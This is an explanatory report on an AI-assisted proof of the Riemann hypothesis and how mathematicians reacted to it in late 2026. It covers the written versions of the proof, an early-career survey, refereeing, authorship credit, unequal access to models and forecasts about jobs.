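Yates suggested that the proof might be mathematics' Move 37. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and many commentators thought its 37th move in the second game was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and players came to admire the move. Yates expects people to look back on the Riemann proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest kind of mental work.

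The closest thing to Move 37 in the proof is probably Claude's suggestion of using about √X theta lifts, which Alpöge thought would astonish other mathematicians. In both cases a machine proposed something that experts would not have tried, and it worked. A Go player needs no explanation to know who won, and the kernel's check of a proof has a similarly clear result. But De Toffoli and Duede reject the comparison with games, because mathematicians want new concepts, theories and questions as well as such a result.

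Yates also sees the hypothesis as more than a game to be won. He first heard of it at school, and compares its proof to waking up to find that a mountain he had always seen from his bedroom window has disappeared. Alpöge's understated announcement sent shivers down his spine.

Cutts (2026) makes another comparison in *AI is turning math into a science*. Mathematicians are used to being "telescope and astronomer in one" because they both produce the mathematics and interpret it, but AI can separate the two roles. This comparison suits the Riemann proof better than the one with Move 37, because it treats the code as something to investigate. Astronomers can be sure an object exists long before they can explain it, and they still consider the observation meaningful in the meantime.

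### What specialists understood by early December

On the day of the announcement, Tao ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them. The Euler proof came first because it was readable. The Navier–Stokes proof came second because its strategy was clear but it still needed a properly written paper. The Riemann proof came last. Tao expected it to take some time to digest, although mathematicians could at least ask a human author about it. Aaronson expected this to take years, since human mathematicians move "only at biological speeds".

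Mathematicians took several years to understand Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture. He posted it in three preprints in 2002 and 2003, and teams of mathematicians wrote long accounts that filled in his arguments. A similar effort has begun for the Riemann proof. According to Fukui, the mathematicians Sahay, Sawin and Silberman proposed an open online collaboration three days after the certification, with a readable proof as one of its goals.

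A complete written version appeared before the end of November. Baiying Liu's *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives a proof of about 700 pages for all Dirichlet L-functions, which includes the original hypothesis. It follows the shorter version by Luke Sernau and colleagues but cites only the existing mathematical literature and does not rely on the Lean code. Unlike the guides by Michael Rubinstein and Olga Holtz, it also sets out to prove the hard estimate about primes.

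Its introduction gives a fairly clear picture of why the estimate holds. Liu builds a large family of automorphic forms and measures the volume they span, much as two arrows in a plane span a parallelogram. The proof then bounds this volume from both sides. Let R be, roughly, the amount by which a weighted count of primes up to x exceeds its expected value, and let m be the number of theta lifts in the chain. In the simplest case, where the chosen forms span the whole space, Liu's two bounds combine to give

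A − 3L ≤ A − mR + L + 2I

Here A is a common scale, and L and I are error terms. The right side comes from the upper bound. The larger the excess of primes, the smaller the volume, and each lift in the chain adds to the effect. The left side comes from the lower bound, which rests on arithmetic. The forms have coefficients that behave somewhat like whole numbers, and a whole number that is not zero cannot be smaller than 1 in size, so the volume cannot shrink too far. Cancelling A and rearranging gives

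mR ≤ 4L + 2I

This resembles Stepanov's inequality, with the length of the chain in place of the multiplicity. Liu sets m to the smallest power of two at least √x, so for x = 1,000,000 the chain has 1,024 lifts. Dividing by m reduces the permitted excess by a factor of about √x. On the appropriate scale, Liu can keep the errors below any small power of x, which leaves the bound the Riemann hypothesis requires.

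The inequality also helps explain why Claude suggested √X and not something larger. A much longer chain with the same errors would force the excess below the size of the waves from zeros on the critical line. Those zeros exist, so the errors have to grow enough to cancel the gain. Controlling them up to √x takes most of the 700 pages.

The proof therefore no longer exists only as code. This undermines De Toffoli and Duede's second premise more than their first, because someone was able to write an intelligible proof from the formal one. But having a written proof does not mean that the community understands it. The Lean certificate covers the theorem, not Liu's text, so specialists still have to check the written argument. Liu used Codex and Claude for drafting, reasoning and auditing, and thanks Kaiwen Jin for pointing out an error.

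The method has also proved useful beyond the original problem. On 29 November, Liu and the company Axiom separately released proofs of the corresponding hypothesis for the zeta functions of two broad classes of number systems. One such system consists of the numbers that can be built from fractions and a solution of x³ − 4x + 1 = 0, whose three solutions are all real. Alpöge's theorems do not cover its zeta function. According to Liu, both papers compare volumes after a chain of theta lifts, but they do so quite differently.

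De Toffoli and Duede had asked for ideas that mathematicians can use to make further progress, and within nine days of the announcement these ideas had led to new theorems. It is harder to judge from the papers how well people, rather than AI models, had understood them. Jack Thorne's Cambridge talk two days later, which Plus Maths covered, gave a wide audience of mathematicians one of their first chances to hear a specialist explain the proof in person.

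## What mathematicians expect for research, training and credit

The number theorist Jack Thorne gave a talk in Cambridge explaining a proof he had not written. Many established mathematicians expect this kind of explaining to become a much larger part of their profession. But in a survey of graduate students and postdocs in September and October 2026, more than half said they would not want a career built on it.

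### Which work stays with people

Mathematicians and AI researchers at a Stanford symposium in spring 2026 roughly agreed that AI was already changing how people do mathematics, according to The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’* (2026). They expected people to keep the hardest parts of the work: defining the right concepts, understanding why a proof works and deciding which questions matter.

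By September, not everyone believed that new ideas would continue to come from humans. The computer scientist Amit Sahai (2026) wrote in *We’re gonna need a lot more mathematicians* that the AI systems he had worked with were already producing beautiful ideas. He remembered fellow students who gave up on research because the best students learned so much faster, and he expected all mathematicians to feel outpaced in the same way. The Riemann proof later partly supported both views, since Alpöge chose the direction and Claude suggested the long chain of theta lifts.

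Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT accept that AI may eventually become better than people even at choosing questions. In *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), they argue that mathematics would still need people because its purpose is to expand human understanding as well as to produce theorems. They expect mathematicians to explore a much larger subject, interpret what AI finds, repair and formalise the existing literature, and develop new ways of explaining results. Their argument does not require people to be better than machines at any task, so it would still hold if AI improved. It does not address how many mathematicians would be paid to do this work.

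Fields Medal winner Shing-Tung Yau called the Riemann proof a good omen, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). He expects mathematics to become more like physics and chemistry. A machine may provide the answer first, and people will then work out why it is true, extract the methods and ask new questions. He thinks taste, the sense of which problems deserve study, will be the hardest human ability to replace. In a lecture he summarised in *Math 2.0* (2026), Tao proposed using AI to sustain the mathematical community and criticised the current emphasis on automated problem-solving.

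In *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, Frank Calegari (2026) doubted that solving problems could ever finish a field. OpenAI's October release had barely touched the central problems of the Langlands programme, a network of conjectures that links number theory to symmetry. Even if it had solved them all, he wrote, calling number theory solved would be as naive as saying that the periodic table solved chemistry.

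Mathematicians can test what AI does today, but they can't yet test whether taste or theory-building will remain human, because that depends on future models. Such predictions can quickly become outdated, as Tao's forecast of 2050 for the Riemann hypothesis did.

### The survey of early-career mathematicians

Three MIT graduate students thought Fields Medal winners and professors with secure jobs were dominating the debate. They first surveyed their own department, then ran an anonymous online survey of graduate students and postdocs elsewhere from 17 September to 8 October. In *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff report answers from 268 people at nearly 60 institutions. About 85 per cent were graduate students and the rest postdocs. Most worked in pure mathematics, and most were in the United States.

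They were most struck that 69.9 per cent of respondents said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* and Romero's *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026) give figures for several other questions, most of which show a similar balance.

| Question | Negative answer | Positive answer | People who answered |
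|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | 69.9% lower | 9% higher | 266 |
| Getting a tenure-track job | 76.3% harder | 6.9% easier | 262 |
| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more | 263 |
| Using AI for research | 54.8% dislike it | 31% like it | 230 |

According to Radar Digital, 81 per cent of respondents had considered changing their plans because of AI, but only 8 per cent had decided to. About three-quarters would be unhappy if AI solved a problem they had worked on, including 86 people who would be very unhappy. Six would be very happy.

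Many mathematicians use AI despite disliking it. Among those who listed their uses, 85 per cent use it to search the literature, 68 per cent to look for errors and 54 per cent to prove specific results, while 13 per cent have generated complete proofs with it. One respondent would have preferred never to use it, but felt pressure to keep up with colleagues who did.

Others said AI helped them understand papers faster or get stuck less often. One had used it to answer several research questions and was excited to see the solutions. Another got more done with AI but was much more pessimistic, expecting it to take over the remaining work within a year or two.

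When asked why they do mathematics, respondents chose deep understanding and beauty more often than solving problems, according to DeepTech. Yet more than half would not want a career whose main creative task was "proof digestion", such as giving talks and writing surveys and textbooks.

The written answers help explain this. Some respondents said that understanding comes from searching for a proof. One compared an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks. Every plank is solid, but someone who walks across has never touched the rock of the valley and does not know why the bridge had to be there. A few disagreed, including one who had always just wanted to know the answer, however it was found. Another respondent doubted that anyone would fund proof digestion on a large scale, and suspected that the idea appealed mainly to people who already had tenure.

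### A self-selected sample

The 268 respondents were not a random sample. Brandenberger and colleagues asked people they knew to forward the form to their departments, and it also spread by word of mouth and in conference group chats. They call the survey an informal temperature check and warn that their own views may have influenced the questions and which groups they contacted.

With a random sample of this size, the true figure would probably be within about 5.5 percentage points of 69.9 per cent. But worried people may have been more likely to answer. If they were twice as likely as everyone else, about 70 per cent of answers would come from worried people even if only 54 per cent of all early-career mathematicians thought their chances had fallen (108 answers from worried people for every 46 from others). The survey figure could also be too low, if people who had already lost interest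 ignored the form.

The headline question also measures only the direction of a change. A fall in someone's chance of staying from 90 to 85 per cent counts the same as a fall from 90 to 10, so the figure does not mean that 70 per cent intend to leave.

The form opened nine days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement. Almost all the answers arrived before the October release, and all of them arrived before the Riemann proof. They therefore cannot confirm the reasonable guess that the mood worsened afterwards.

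Romero, a commentator on AI, took the survey results as a sign that the field is dying, though he too noted that they record changing expectations rather than what people will eventually do. The survey is good evidence that people at dozens of universities were seriously discouraged before the most dramatic AI results appeared. It is much weaker evidence of how common that discouragement was, and it can't be used to predict how many people will leave.

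### Who checks the papers

AI can produce papers faster than people can referee them. Geoff Brumfiel covered the problem for NPR on 21 October in *AI is shaking up the field of mathematics. But what comes next?* (2026), whose summary describes AI-written proofs as a lot of extra homework for mathematicians. The strain on reviewing was one of the few worries that survey respondents shared regardless of their general opinion of AI.

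Junior people already do some of this work. Several professors had given one respondent AI-generated proofs to check. The respondent found this insulting because it turned a collaborator into a "machine checker". Another had been stuck for weeks because of an AI-generated paper closely related to their project. They could not work out what its main theorem stated, and none of its human authors could explain it clearly.

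Many mathematicians use AI for checking too. Najib Idrissi (2026) writes in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* that he gives a promising argument to two or three other models, asks them to find mistakes and then reads it critically himself. He does not take agreement among the models as proof that the argument is correct, because their errors are not independent. Three independent checkers that each missed a certain mistake one time in five would all miss it less than one time in a hundred, but if they shared the same blind spot, they would all miss it one time in five.

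One survey respondent suggested that journals refuse any paper whose author cannot submit a video lecture explaining it. This would expose authors who do not understand their own papers and might save referees time, but someone would still have to watch and judge the lecture.

In mid-October the Simons Foundation, a private funder of science, announced a $15 million programme with OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepTech reports that it will pay for workshops, checking AI-assisted results and developing standards. A commenter on Tao's blog objected that the sum would cover only a few dozen two-year postdocs, and thought the programme would mostly help AI companies get their output understood and do little about the shortage of long-term jobs.

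### What a doctoral student should work on

Doctoral students could traditionally spend months on a known open problem and publish a partial result. Several respondents thought this had become too risky. One had abandoned or avoided at least two projects for fear of working on a problem for months, only for AI to solve it with a single prompt. Another said that partial results were no longer publishable because someone might soon solve the whole problem.

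The same fear discourages people from talking about their work. One research group showed a visiting graduate student some unfinished problems, which the group had agreed to attempt with little help from AI. The student later sent the group's leader an AI-generated proof of one of them without warning anyone first. Other respondents had stopped sharing work in progress or listing open problems at the end of their papers. These are individual accounts, but the incentive is clear, because a stranger can now turn a good question into a paper much more easily.

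Students also need problems that teach them something. One respondent's first paper came from a simple but tedious calculation that an older student needed. AI could probably do it now, but the respondent had learned a great deal from it and gained a mentor for the rest of the PhD. The respondent wanted supervisors to keep giving students such projects. Another respondent often asked AI to explain difficult papers step by step, and found it harder each time to work through one alone.

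In *What should we tell our students?* (2026), Álvaro Lozano-Robledo advised students to "Keep calm and carry on studying math." He had also said that it would be paradoxical not to want to join a field during a scientific revolution. An anonymous PhD student replied that this completely missed the reason they did mathematics. In *A Response to “Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?”* (2026), Lozano-Robledo accepted many of the student's concerns and urged senior colleagues to read them. He still encouraged students to stay, because nobody is in charge of mathematics and the people who see the dangers can help to change it. This is a reason to stay for students who can take the risk, but it doesn't help them choose a problem.

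Etingof and Gerovitch argue that if AI can write a decent paper in an hour, a list of papers no longer shows what its author can do. They propose that universities judge candidates more by talks, discussion, oral examination, mentoring and collaborative work. A student could then benefit from studying a problem thoroughly even if AI solved it first. In an interview that DeepTech cites, the German mathematician Moritz Kaßmann similarly said that being the first to prove a theorem had been central to hiring and promotion until the end of August. He said the field now had to give more weight to clear explanation, building communities and opening new directions.

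Bryna Kra of Northwestern University said at an MIT panel on 16 November that mathematics had changed more in two months than in the previous hundred years (Chu, 2026, *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future*). More than half of the survey's respondents thought their departments were doing too little about AI. In *Mathematics is a subject for the young*, Tristan Buckmaster (2026) argued that senior mathematicians have a duty to protect young researchers' ideas and recognise their contributions.

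### Who counts as the author

The September dispute over Navier–Stokes was mainly about which people deserved credit, whereas the Riemann proof raised the question of whether an AI model deserves any. In a column of 24 November, Kakaes pointed out that Alpöge's announcement describes Claude as if it were another person.

The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed since June, is the closest thing to an agreed rule. It asks mathematicians to disclose their use of AI and says that credit and responsibility belong to people. Timothy Gowers saw a difficulty with assigning credit this way after OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a problem about points in the plane. The model had used difficult mathematics that people had developed, but he thought no human should get credit for the solution itself.

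David Holmes, who helped to write the declaration, told Kakaes that an author has the idea, writes the text, takes responsibility for mistakes and can answer questions, and that other mathematicians judge the author's ability by the result. The Riemann proof divides these roles in an unusual way. Alpöge announced it under his own name, although Claude had proposed an essential idea and Alpöge could not yet explain the whole proof.

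AI companies credit their results in different ways. OpenAI has put only the company's name on its results since the unit distance paper in May, and a spokesperson said one of the papers was the work of everyone there. Anthropic has listed Claude as an author. Google DeepMind still names its researchers. Readers of a DeepMind paper therefore know whom to ask about it, whereas the name of a company or model does not identify anyone who has agreed to answer questions.

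About half of new mathematics papers now disclose some use of AI, according to Kakaes. Johannes Schmitt, another co-author of the declaration, says some authors conceal it, so the true share is probably higher. Hexagon, a new preprint server, requires a person to take responsibility for every paper, often under the label "Contributed by". That person must state how much of the text AI wrote and how much of the paper they understand. This is more informative than a yes or no about AI use, although Hexagon still relies on contributors' honesty.

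Qi Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes a stricter way to assign credit. Evaluators would subtract everything that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person had done it by hand. The author would get credit for what remained, such as choosing the problem, making a decisive observation, creating concepts or organising a theory. Because the tools keep improving, a proof that got its author a job one year might count for nothing the next, and students could not know which skills would still count.

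In *AI and Mathematics*, András Juhász (2026) puts less emphasis on who made a discovery. He thinks the goal should be to increase public mathematical knowledge and understanding, whether people, AI or both do the work. He would protect people's ability to explore mathematics, but would not leave problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working.

### Unequal access

Even released models are expensive for a student. Of the 181 survey respondents who said how they paid for AI subscriptions, 62 per cent used at least some of their own money. According to DeepTech, about 17 per cent of all respondents paid $200 a month, or $2,400 a year, for ChatGPT Pro. One respondent feared that hiring would become a class struggle between people who could afford the best models and those who could not.

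AI companies have begun to reduce this gap. In November OpenAI expanded a free access programme that aims to reach up to 200,000 researchers, and Anthropic offers free use of Claude through several research funders. But Alpöge used an unreleased version of Claude, as Forshaw reported, and OpenAI's October results also came from an unreleased model. Free access to public models helps students compete with students elsewhere, but not with the companies' own researchers, who can use models before release.

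The lack of access also makes research harder to plan. A student choosing a three-year project cannot test whether an internal model can already solve the problem, or find out whether a company has tried. The advisory group AGMAI asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on closed models. Unless they do, outsiders will often learn what the strongest models can do only when a company announces a result.

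### Forecasts about jobs

On 1 December the radio station KQED broadcast *Has AI Changed the Field of Mathematics Forever?*, a discussion with Steven Strogatz of Cornell University and two graduate students, Henry Bosch and Hanna Mularczyk, who co-organised the survey. The producers asked what role human mathematicians would play in discovery, and whether there was still a place for them.

Pessimistic forecasts usually start with money. One survey respondent imagined a university administrator choosing between $2,000 of AI use for a professor and a postdoc at $40,000 a year. If the administrator counted only theorems per dollar, the postdoc would have to produce twenty times as many as the AI. In *Navigating the AI crisis*, Tarik Aougab (2026) describes the principle behind such a choice as giving resources to whoever or whatever is best at producing mathematical truth. He rejects it because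 he considers mathematics a human practice by definition. An administrator who disagrees may still cut the postdoc position. The prices are the respondent's example, and no hiring data supports the forecast yet.

Etingof and Gerovitch make the most detailed case for optimism, based partly on evidence. Excellent lectures have been online for years, yet universities still employ people to teach in person. Some mathematics posts depend on endowments that universities generally cannot spend on anything else. People with mathematics PhDs have also found good jobs outside universities, but this is the weakest guide to the future because AI may change those jobs too. Teaching is a better reason to expect some stability, and DeepTech, in an otherwise gloomy article, also thinks it could protect the current generation for a few years.

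Sahai and Siniša Slijepcevic are more optimistic. Sahai expects the world to need many more mathematicians, even though they will be unable to keep up with AI. In *Letter to young mathematicians*, Slijepcevic (2026), a professor in Zagreb who also runs a company, calls the upheaval creative destruction and believes that mathematicians are more needed than at any point in history. Some survey respondents thought demand might rise because keeping up with AI's results would take more people. All of this is possible, but only if someone pays for the extra work.

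Seniority may explain part of the difference in mood. On 5 October, Jeremy Avigad wrote in *The Future of Mathematics* (2026) that he found the tone of the community's blog posts generally positive and encouraging. Professors wrote many of those posts, while the survey reached people without permanent jobs at about the same time.

In *AI, Mathematics, Education, and a public goods problem*, Gireeja Ranade (2026) describes the effect she saw on students. The day after the Navier–Stokes announcement, one came to her office hours to talk about what it meant and said, "I really need some therapy." Another no longer felt like making any effort, because AI could do everything with a prompt. Ranade worries about whether the next generation will have jobs and whether enough students will be motivated to train for them. Too few students could train even if the optimists are right about jobs, because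 students have to decide whether to spend years on a PhD before anyone knows how many jobs there will be.
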